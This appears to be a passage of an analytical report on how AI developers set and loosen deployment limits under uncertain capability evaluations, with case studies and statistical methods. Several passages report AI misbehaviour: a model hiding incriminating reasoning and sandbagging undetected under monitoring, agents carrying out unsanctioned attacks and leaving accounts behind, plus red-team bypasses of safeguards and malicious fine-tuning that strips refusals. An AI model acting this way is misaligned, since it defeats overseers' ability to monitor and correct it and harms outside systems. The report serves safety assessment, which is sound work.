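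The strict default also breaks the circle. Under the company's original rule, basic containment was self-consistent for the first model because its offline score of 46 justified it. Under the strict default it isn't, because 46 offline doesn't rule out 60 online. The company has to move to strong containment, where it can run the missing test. The first model scores 63 and stays in strong containment. The second scores 52 and can leave, but if it gains 2 tasks a month, it could reach 60 in four months, so the company has to test it again before then.

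A company that applies the rule mechanically can still benefit from weak testing. Suppose it adds a fixed allowance of 17 tasks to any offline score and ignores later gains. A score of 46 becomes 63 and fails, while the 31 that the same model got with a plain scaffold becomes 48 and passes. To remove this incentive, the allowance has to grow as elicitation gets weaker, here by at least the 15 tasks that separate the two scaffolds. A reviewer who can't tell how hard the evaluators tried should treat the test as if nobody had run it.

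Good tests are expensive, and few developers ran the most demanding kind in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists a trial of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task for only one, Anthropic. Under a loose default, the other six would face no tighter limits for lacking such a trial.

### How much doubt to accept

No test brings the probability of danger to zero, so a company that took "cannot rule out" literally would never loosen anything. It has to decide how much doubt it will accept, and it can do so by comparing costs. Let C be the cost of the stronger safeguards for the period, including the useful work they prevent. Let H be the harm to expect under the loose limit if the model is in fact over the threshold, and s the share of that harm that the safeguards would prevent. The safeguards are worth having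 when the probability that the model is over the threshold exceeds

p* = C / (sH)

Suppose strong containment costs $2 million for three months. If the model is over the threshold, the company estimates a 10% chance that someone will steal it and do $500 million of damage, so H is $50 million. If strong containment would prevent 80% of that harm, or $40 million, p* is 2/40, or 5%. The company needs to be at least 95% sure that the model is under the threshold before it relaxes containment.

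Nobody knows these inputs precisely, but the formula shows what the standard should depend on. Slight doubt is enough to justify acting when the safeguards impose little burden or the possible harm is very large. The model scored 46, and the company can't be 95% sure that internet access wouldn't raise that to 60, because a change of scaffold had already added 15 tasks and another gain of that size would bring the score to 61.

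### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first released a model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards in May 2025. All its earlier models had the baseline safeguards, ASL-2. ASL-3 adds protection against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and against criminals and other non-state groups who might steal the model's weights. A model needs ASL-3 safeguards if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use one of these weapons.

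Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models distinguishes rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, which can show that it is above one. In the main trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had ordinary internet resources, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and the average scores were 25% without Claude, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% with the larger Claude Opus 4.

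| Test | Anthropic's lines | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to the group without Claude | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant extra risk from 5× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Virology task 1 | Rule out below 0.50, rule in above 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2 | Rule out below 0.50, rule in above 0.80 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | Concern above 80% (27 of 33) | 17 | 17 |

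The evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. It crossed the rule-in line on one virology task, but it did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions, and everyone in the planning trial made critical mistakes. Its ratio of 2.53 was below the line that Anthropic considered acceptable. A company with a loose default could have accepted that result, but Anthropic judged it too close to the line to rule out the need for ASL-3. The size of the trial supports that judgement, because the control group's average of 25% had an error of 13 points either way. If the true figure was 20%, Opus 4's ratio would be 63/20, or 3.15, which is over the line.

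The same reasoning raises doubts about Anthropic's decision to keep Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. If the true average for the group without Claude were 15%, which is within the error, Sonnet 4's ratio would be 42/15, exactly 2.8. Both its virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's own lines called for more evaluation. Anthropic commented that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-*in* line, but that is the test for a loose default. Anthropic had other grounds, including Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 performed much like the previous model, so the decision may well have been right. But how strict the strict default is in practice depends on what the company accepts as a convincing test.

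The decision brought in many protections for Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs, rewards for people who report ways to bypass them, and exemptions for vetted users. Anthropic also announced more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the model's weights and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them under that limit.

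Anthropic could act before it was certain because it had these safeguards ready. It had started work on them after its previous release, before it knew whether the next model would need them. When Opus 4 came out, the company was still evaluating whether ASL-3 was necessary, and it reserved the right to remove the protections if it found they weren't needed.

### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The company treated it as having High capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI's system card says there was no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this.

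SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, gave the agent ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. It answered 4, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. It did no better than o3 on hard virology questions, and it still performed below the median expert on troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Experts who spent several hours with it thought it could do days of research in minutes, but that its mistakes could set a fairly experienced person back by months.

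Two of SecureBio's tests show why a strict default is useful. While they were running, the product appeared to change, and the agent began answering after about 15 seconds instead of working through many steps. Its scores fell below o3's, which would count as evidence of safety under a loose default.

OpenAI's main reason was that its previous models had already been close to the High threshold, and it thought several minor improvements could together take a model past it. A developer that only checks whether each model is much more dangerous than the last might never notice that one had crossed the threshold.

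The decision activated refusal training on a detailed list of biological topics, two layers of automated screening on all the agent's traffic, and human review that could lead to a ban. An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) believed that releasing the model without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the classification as an example for other developers.

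### Anthropic's AI research threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic announced, on the basis of a forecast, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner compares three versions of the company's securities filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold.

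The company had reason to rely on a forecast, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic's filing gives no figure or date for the expected speed-up and no indication of which models will cause it. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it had to leave out of its assessment.

Acting on an expectation is more cautious than waiting for proof, but less strict than the 2025 default. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers this threshold met if it *determines* that the conditions hold. METR later found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. If Anthropic couldn't rule out a crossing at the time, the 2025 rule would have required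 it to act months sooner.

The decision also changed less than the one about Opus 4. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats. It also plans to carry out ambitious security research, assess its models' alignment systematically, and build an internal team that finds more ways past its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do. Most of this was already under way. Mowshowitz notes that the company's roadmap had set January 2027 as the target date for the internal team and for progress on the logs. After the determination, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

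Mowshowitz objects that none of these measures deals with the central danger of automated research, that capabilities grow too fast for anyone to keep up. Logs and alignment assessments would help people notice trouble, but they wouldn't slow that growth. A limit on how much of the work AI may do would come closer to addressing the danger. Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news site DoNews that Anthropic has no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, and that it is considering a policy change to preserve human control.

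### Measuring a deliberate worst case

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on safeguards, because anyone can train away the model's refusals and run it without classifiers. Under the strict default, the weights therefore stay private unless the developer can rule out danger from the model even after an attacker has modified it.

OpenAI tried to do this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticise earlier open releases for reporting how often the published version refused dangerous requests, since attackers can change that. They instead fine-tuned the models themselves as an attacker would, which they call *malicious fine-tuning*. They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million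 dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

They first used reinforcement learning to reward the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with little loss of ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it a command line and a browser but blocking websites that contained the solutions.

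They compared the results with o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The training made a large difference in biology. On one set of questions about biological threats, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human experts. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. On SecureBio's tests it was roughly level with o3, and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model with browsing.

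The training did little to improve the model's hacking. The original model had never refused these tasks, and its failures came mostly from general faults such as mismanaging its time or giving up on promising approaches. No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Three other elicitation methods added at most four percentage points each. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High capability level in either field.

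This is much better evidence than a refusal rate. In the margin formula, it moves part of the guess, u, into the measured score, m, but some of the guess remains. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had little training data, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that more elaborate scaffolds might have helped. XBOW's results with GPT-5, published the same month, suggest that scaffolds can matter a great deal in hacking. Attackers can also use techniques invented after 2025, for as long as copies of the model exist.

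Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models but didn't fine-tune those models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. That error is on the cautious side. But the comparison measures only added risk, and they warn that a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, could bring open models to High without any single release looking important.

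The same accumulation had led OpenAI to treat ChatGPT agent as High a month earlier. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, which it rated below High but which belonged to the generation it had described as on the cusp. The agent beat o3 on some tasks, while the fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly trailed it, but the consequences of a High rating differed far more. Treating the agent as High meant adding safeguards, whereas treating gpt-oss as High would have meant not publishing it, because the safeguards that High requires can't be applied to published weights.

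### Safeguards as a second uncertain estimate

Once a company treats a model as over the threshold, its limit depends on how well the safeguards work, which someone also has to estimate. Testing safeguards has the same problem as testing capabilities. A red team that gets past a classifier proves that the classifier has a weakness, but a red team may also fail because it didn't try hard enough.

OpenAI tested the layers protecting ChatGPT agent separately. The model itself responded safely to 87.9% of a set of difficult prompts written by biologists. A fast classifier recognised 96.0% of biology-related content, and a slower monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a hard test. If the layers failed independently and these rates applied to the same attacks, the share of attacks that got through would be

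0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 2.4%

Someone who tried 100 different attacks would have about a 91% chance of at least one success. The real figure could be higher, because attacks that get past one layer may well get past the next, or lower, because most of these tests were harder than ordinary use and OpenAI might ban the attacker long before the hundredth attempt. A single success would also be far from enough to build a weapon, which OpenAI thinks would take weeks or months of help.

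Over four rounds of testing, AISI found seven attacks that worked across many dangerous requests. It had help that ordinary attackers lack, including access to the monitor's written reasoning. OpenAI blocked all seven, but AISI had not yet tested the updated system when OpenAI published the system card. The evidence for the final version's safety was therefore that known attacks no longer worked.

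The choice of statistical test can also shift the burden of proof back to showing danger. OpenAI quizzed people without biology training on producing two dangerous agents, with and without access to the protected product. It then tested whether the product's benefit exceeded 0.6 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, and found no significant evidence that it did (p-values of 0.95 and 0.99). Under the strict default, the question is instead whether the data rule out an effect that large. For a one-sided test of this at the same boundary, the p-values are one minus the originals, or about 0.05 and 0.01. The data are therefore evidence against a large effect, though only barely for one of the agents. A moderate effect is still possible, since the average score on that agent's quiz rose from 44.7% to 50.5%.

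Imperfect safeguards are still worth having. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is over the threshold and a 10% chance that its safeguards would fail. The chance of having a dangerous model with nothing to stop its misuse is then 30% under the loose default and 3% under the strict one.

Testing safeguards is also less hazardous than testing capabilities. Before it released Opus 4, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its new classifiers while they were protecting an older and weaker model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic could learn something about the classifiers without using Opus 4, so estimates of how well safeguards work don't depend on the operating limit the way capability estimates do. If someone finds a way past a classifier, Anthropic aims to strengthen it within days or weeks. This doesn't work for theft of a model's weights, because improving security afterwards doesn't bring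 them back.

### Thresholds that stop warning

If every new model is classified as High because danger can't be ruled out, the classification gives no information about which models are more dangerous. The month after it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI treated GPT-5's main reasoning model as High in biology and again said that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. A reader can't tell from the two classifications whether GPT-5 was more dangerous than the agent, or whether either had reached the threshold.

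The company also has less reason to find out whether a model needs its protections. Anthropic had said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. Fourteen months later, it promised in version 3.4 of its policy to maintain or improve them. That may be sensible, since later models were more capable, but a restriction adopted because of a doubt can then become permanent without anyone resolving the doubt.

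Version 2.2 partly addressed this by requiring a check on the next threshold up. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Opus 4, reports tests for ruling out ASL-4, the next level, alongside some additional ASL-3 tests. The reliability of the check depends on those tests, which were immature in 2025. Anthropic called its work on ASL-4 threats preliminary. One of its tests, on unusual biological engineering, had no clear pass mark, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 already seemed to exceed the level the test's designers expected from human experts. A developer can preserve some warning by continuing to publish scores on the old tests, so that readers can see how fast capabilities are improving even when a model's classification no longer changes.

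### The cost of false alarms

A strict default, like a wide margin, restricts some harmless models, and its safeguards also block some harmless users. In OpenAI's hard test of the slower monitor, about 35% of the content it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI had chosen to accept more mistaken flags in order to catch more dangerous content.

The proportion of flagged requests that are mistakes is usually higher in real use because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and a monitor catches 84% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would stop 84 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Many of those harmless requests could come from biologists or security researchers, whose work most resembles an attacker's.

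Developers reply that they can keep restrictions narrow and exempt people they trust. Anthropic's first ASL-3 classifiers covered only biological weapons, and OpenAI planned to give vetted biodefence and life-science users a less restricted agent. These measures help established institutions most. Anthropic's exemptions went to organisations it already had a relationship with, so a new laboratory or a student would have had to put up with false alarms.

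### When no safeguard is strong enough

The strict default is easiest to follow when the next level of safeguards exists. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had thresholds that would require ASL-4 protection, but it left most of the details to a later update. When a model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold, the company has to halt development until it has specified safeguards for that level. If doubt alone counts as crossing such a threshold, it can stop a company's most important project. Its evaluators would then be under great pressure to find that they can rule the danger out.

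Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy was partly a response to this problem, since the new policy no longer promises that the company will stop alone while competitors continue. Mowshowitz relays another critic's argument that if a company can't trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause, its voluntary self-governance has failed. The strict default was supposed to make that measurement less important, because a company that couldn't measure well enough would take the cautious option, but it doesn't help if the company isn't willing to take any cautious option.

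The best response is to build safeguards before tests show they are needed, as Anthropic did for Opus 4. A developer can also act on doubt without stopping everything, as OpenAI did with Astra when it paused only the work that didn't meet stricter controls and used the time to test. Neither response covers a model for which nobody knows how to build adequate safeguards.

The company in the worked example can make it harder to relax its standard later by writing down p* before it sees the score. If it has written that it needs to be 95% sure at a cost of $2 million, it can't quietly settle for 70% when the cost turns out to be higher. It may still decide that the higher cost justifies a looser standard, since the formula allows for that, but it would have to say so and show the new figures.

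## Widening and tightening the limit in steps

A strict default determines the initial limit, but a company will usually want to loosen it later. It can do so in steps, permitting a little more use each time, watching what happens, and returning to the earlier limit if something goes wrong. Two methods from other fields make this process precise. SafeOpt, from machine learning, identifies which untried settings are safe to try next. Conservative Bayesian inference, from software reliability, is used to calculate how much longer a system can run, given that it has not failed so far.

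### Expanding from a safe starting point

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm designed to find the best setting of a system without trying harmful ones. One application was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured rats, where a bad choice of electrodes can be painful and set back recovery. SafeOpt starts from a *seed set* of one or more settings already known to be safe.

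Each setting x has a true value f(x), which nobody knows, and the setting is safe if f(x) is at least h. Every trial gives a noisy measurement of f. From the measurements so far, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the value of every setting and puts a confidence interval around each prediction. The interval is narrow near settings that the algorithm has tried and wide far from them. SafeOpt uses the bottom of the interval, ℓ(x). It also assumes that f changes by at most L for each unit of distance, d, between two settings. It can then add a new setting x′ to the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

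ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

Suppose the company in the worked example wants to let an agent work unattended for longer. It scores how reliably the agent keeps to its instructions, from 0 to 100, and requires at least 70. At one hour, the lower bound on the score is 90. If reliability falls by at most 5 points an hour, the company can raise the limit to 5 hours, since 90 − 5 × 4 = 70. Trials at 5 hours then give a lower bound of 78, so the company can raise the limit to 6.6 hours, since 78 − 5 × 1.6 = 70. The steps get shorter as the score approaches the threshold.

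In each round, SafeOpt tries the most uncertain setting among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. Sui and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that always tried the most promising safe setting. The simpler method sometimes got stuck because it skipped unpromising settings at the edge of the safe set, where testing would have enlarged the set to include better ones. A company that tests only the uses it expects to sell could get stuck in the same way.

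If its assumptions hold, including that the seed is safe and L is large enough, SafeOpt stays within safe settings throughout, with a probability the user chooses in advance, and eventually finds a setting close to the best one it can reach. In Sui and colleagues' experiment with real film ratings, where the true L was unknown, SafeOpt recommended films below the threshold, though very rarely.

SafeOpt can miss safe settings that it could only reach by trying unsafe ones. Suppose the agent's reliability drops below 70 between 7 and 10 hours, then recovers to 80 at 12 hours because a person reviews the work at hour 10 and restarts the agent. A 12-hour limit would be safe, but SafeOpt wouldn't reach it from the one-hour seed, however many trials it ran at 6 or 7 hours, because it would have to try the unsafe limits in between.

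The company was stuck under basic containment for a similar reason. Online tests under strong containment were safe, but no series of offline tests could have led to them. The company needed a second starting point, which it got by paying for strong containment. A later algorithm, *GoSafe* (2021), looks for separate safe regions by also trying settings outside the current safe set and stopping those experiments early. That requires someone to notice trouble before it does any harm, and in July AISI took three days to notice it.

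### How far a clean record extends

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask how much longer a system that has run for some time without a mishap can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds a chosen level, such as 5%. They call this period the *confidence horizon*. Their main example is a fleet of self-driving vehicles.

A standard Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible mishap rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only one number, P, the probability, judged before operation starts, that the system has no fault that could cause the mishap. For everything else it assumes the worst case consistent with P, which is a fault that causes mishaps too rarely to have been noticed so far but often enough to cause one soon.

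Let y be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the past period without a mishap, and let the future period be k times as long. The chance of getting through the future period as well is

R = [P + (1 − P)y¹⁺ᵏ] / [P + (1 − P)y]

The method uses whichever y makes R smallest. For P = 82% and a future as long as the past, the worst y is about 0.48, and R is 95%. Bishop and colleagues give these values for 95% confidence:

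| Confidence beforehand that the system has no such fault (P) | Further operation supported, as a multiple of past operation (k) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 75% | 0.6 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 92% | 5 |
| Just under 95% | 100 |

A company that is 92% sure beforehand that the system will never cause the mishap, and has seen 1,000 clean sessions, can permit another 5,000. If those are clean too, it has seen 6,000 and can permit another 30,000. The total risk over all the stages is at most the remaining 8%.

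The horizon is an amount of use, so it covers less calendar time as use grows. Permission for 5,000 sessions lasts 50 days at 100 sessions a day and 5 days at 1,000. Bishop and colleagues work through a pilot of five vehicles over two years with k = 5. The horizon is ten years if the fleet doesn't change. It drops to ten months if production starts at 10 vehicles a month. The horizon stays above 15 months if production starts at 3 a month and rises to 10 a month after a year.

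The last row of the table shows that the record itself provides little support for a very large expansion. To permit 100 times as much use as before with 95% confidence, the company has to be nearly 95% confident before it starts. For an AI model, that prior confidence comes largely from the capability estimate, so the circular dependence returns. If weak elicitation leads the company to set P at 92% when 75% would be fair, it will permit 5,000 sessions instead of 600.

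Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone can have much confidence that a complex machine-learning system has no faults. For those systems, they suggest starting from confidence that the mishap rate is below some very low figure, which for a short early period works much like confidence that there are no faults. They note that a single mishap completely undermines confidence in this method, which they consider reasonable early on, when a safe enough system should have had none.

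### No incidents in 3,000 sessions

A simpler calculation needs no prior confidence. It turns round the earlier rule for test runs, that evaluators need about 3/p clean runs to be 95% confident that a rate is below p. After n independent sessions without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the rate per session is the p that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With no incidents in 3,000 sessions, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1% per session. If the company then opens the model to the public and it runs for 10 million sessions, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 incidents. The true number may be zero, but 3,000 sessions are too few to tell the difference. To bring the bound down to one incident in 10 million sessions, the company would need 30 million sessions without an incident.

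Self-driving cars have the same problem. Bishop and colleagues cite an estimate that a developer would need 275 million miles without a fatality to be 95% confident that its cars kill no more often than the average American driver. Prior evidence reduces that distance, but even someone who was already 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than the average driver would need 69 million miles.

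Two common problems raise the bound for an AI model. First, "no incidents" means only that nobody detected one. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). If monitoring catches a share c of incidents, the bound becomes 3/(cn), so a monitor that misses half of them doubles it to 0.2%. Second, sessions may be far from independent. If 30 customers each ran the same job 100 times, the company has closer to 30 observations than 3,000, and the bound could be as high as 10%.

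The company can use the bound to decide the size of the next stage. After n clean sessions, if the incident rate is no higher than the bound, another n would cause at most about three incidents on average. If the company can tolerate three minor incidents per stage, it can double the total number of sessions each time and go from 3,000 to 10 million in 12 stages. The sixfold growth that 92% prior confidence allows would take five stages, but that confidence would be the only basis for skipping the other seven.

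### Assumptions that fail for AI models

SafeOpt assumes smoothness, meaning that similar settings give similar results, but this often fails to hold for AI models. In the worked example, the single change of adding internet access adds 17 tasks. Results can also jump from one model to the next, as AISI found with Mythos 5. Earlier models had seemed to leave outsiders alone without being told to.

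SafeOpt's safe set also never shrinks. That is reasonable for a function that stays the same, but people keep finding better ways to use a model, so a safe setting may become unsafe within months. A company that copies the method has to remove settings as well as add them.

Conservative Bayesian inference assumes that the system and its use stay the same, but researchers have extended it to systems that change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes one extension that carries a record of safe operation over to a new version by assuming that the change was an improvement. A more capable AI model is an improvement for its users, but its added capability may also make it more dangerous.

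Evidence about a model's behaviour in one setting can fail to hold in another, even when the model is the same. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI built a simulation of ExploitGym with tempting targets placed around the assigned tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Four weeks later, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results may be right for the conditions tested, which is a good reason not to assume that either will hold under different ones.

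Neither method accounts for adversaries. Few people try to make a particular self-driving car crash, but many look for ways around a model's safeguards. When one of them succeeds and shares the technique, the incident rate can rise from almost zero to a high level in a day. A staged release makes this rise harder to predict because developers admit the most trustworthy users first, and a clean record among them is weak evidence about the public.

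The model may also behave differently while people are watching closely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on purpose, as OpenAI had asked, without being caught. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But if a model can underperform undetected when asked, a long clean record under monitoring no longer rules out that it is doing so unasked.

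Bishop and colleagues expect their model to help people understand the effects of expansion even when its assumptions don't strictly hold. For an AI model, these formulas are best used as an upper limit on how fast to expand. If a fivefold expansion would be too fast under ideal conditions, it is also too fast under real ones.

### Restricted access to cyber-capable models

In 2025, developers mostly staged access by making exceptions, as when Anthropic exempted vetted users from the classifiers on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also raised the possibility of tiered access or phased deployment for models with advanced hacking abilities. In 2026, these became the main ways to release such models.

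In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release widely. The partners in Project Glasswing, as the programme is called, build or maintain software that much of the internet depends on. Their job was to find the flaws before attackers could do the same with other companies' models.

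Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the first results in May. The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Because these results came from real software, they provided evidence about the model's abilities that no simulated network could have.

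Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. People checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical, and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were in fact high or critical. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. The number of fixes was low partly because many reports were recent, but some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

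Anthropic had learned that there were now too few people to check and repair flaws, which matters for how fast to widen access. Adding another thousand organisations that only looked for flaws might have lengthened the list of unrepaired ones. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and that each had to meet security requirements first. It also said that it would shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them.

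Anthropic could learn much less from the programme about misuse by strangers, because no strangers took part. Its condition for general release was much stronger safeguards, not a period without incidents. On 2 June it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built such safeguards yet. By 11 June it had released Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5, to the public. The safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June, but neither Glasswing announcement had set a test for them, so outsiders couldn't check whether Anthropic had met its condition.

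OpenAI admitted more people and relied more on checking who they were. When it launched Trusted Access for Cyber early in 2026, it offered $10 million in credits to teams doing defensive work and said it would adjust the programme based on what it learned from early participants. In April it added tiers in which stricter verification unlocked more powerful abilities, and the top tier received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's narrower approach. With more users, a developer gets more varied evidence sooner, but it also has more accounts to watch, and a criminal may pass verification.

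The programme then moved quickly from model to model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of the next specialised model on 7 May. By August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, approved users could get GPT-5.6-Cyber, and OpenAI had divided access into tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Astra followed in September. OpenAI could reuse what it had learned about verifying users and handling abuse, but because each stage gave users a different model, it couldn't count an earlier model's clean record towards the next one.

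Astra was also released in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of Daybreak organisations would get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow within days. A small group of testers got access to its most advanced hacking abilities, and Daybreak Blue members were to be next. On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and support for people who defend essential services. A few days of limited access is long enough to find a broken classifier or an overloaded server, but far too short to learn much about rare misuse.

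OpenAI launched Astra with tighter safeguards than it planned to keep. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review a flagged action, but a task running through the developer interface stops.

A company should start with a tight filter, because it can loosen the filter later but can't undo an attack that a loose one let through. After that, customers will complain about false alarms every day, but a criminal who gets past the filter has no reason to report it. A company that adjusts its safeguards based on feedback will therefore tend to loosen them. It can correct for this by paying people to attack the safeguards each time before it loosens them, and by counting the successful attacks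 alongside the complaints.

### When to test again

Redwood Research suggests treating a deployment that keeps changing as a series of fixed ones, and repeating the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve. The company still has to decide when each fixed period ends. Company frameworks base this on elapsed time and growth in effective compute, but for a model already in use, other events can be a reason to end the period sooner.

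| Trigger | Why the old result may no longer hold | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A better scaffold becomes available | The evaluators no longer match what an attacker could build | Rerun the tasks that the model failed, using the new scaffold |
| The price of tokens halves | The same budget buys twice as many | Rerun with twice the tokens |
| An incident or a near miss | The estimate or the safeguards were wrong somewhere | Tighten the limit, then test |
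| New tools or a new group of users | The clean record comes from different conditions | Restart the count of clean sessions |
| A fixed date | Something may have changed without anyone noticing | Repeat the full test |

Several small changes can together use up the safety margin, so the company should keep a running total. Its second model solved 52 of the 100 tasks with internet access. Improvements to scaffolds and prompts add about 2 tasks a month. Halving the token price lets the same budget buy twice as many tokens, and at 10 tasks for every tenfold increase in tokens, that adds 10 × log₁₀ 2, or about 3 tasks. After one month and one such price cut, the estimate is 57. A new test and a decision take about a month, during which the model might gain another 2 tasks, so the company should begin the test now rather than wait until the estimate reaches 60.

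Near misses belong on the list because OpenAI and AISI both had warnings before the incidents of July 2026. Those warnings would not have triggered a rule that required harm to an outsider.

Someone also has to be responsible for watching for changes, because a new scaffold won't trigger a test if nobody at the company knows about it. The company could name one person to check public scaffolds and token prices each month, and let the people who handle abuse reports start a test without asking the product team.

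### Withdrawing a model

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off any user's access to it. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 under the export controls of June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company restored the model to a set of US organisations after the government lifted the controls. The episode resulted from a government order rather than a retest, but it shows that a developer can withdraw a frontier model that customers are using and bring it back to a limited group.

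OpenAI has tightened and widened its internal limits in a similar way. On 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, it restarted the large training run it had held back after the Hugging Face incident, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. Fortune reported that OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model that played a key part in the attack.

A company should write its withdrawal plan before it needs it. The plan might have these steps:

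1. Stop the dangerous use first. If the problem is one tool or one group of users, the person on duty should be able to cut it off within minutes without waiting for an investigation.
2. Stop the agents that are already running and cancel their passwords and keys. Ending a session doesn't necessarily end its effects, as with the accounts that an agent left behind at AISI.
3. Return to the last limit that the evidence still supports. If the incident casts doubt on that evidence too, go back further or withdraw the model entirely.
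4. Keep the logs, and warn anyone the model may have harmed.
5. Move customers to a weaker model. A hospital that relies on the withdrawn one to watch its network still needs something in its place.
6. Find the cause and test the repair, then reopen at an early stage with a new count of clean sessions.

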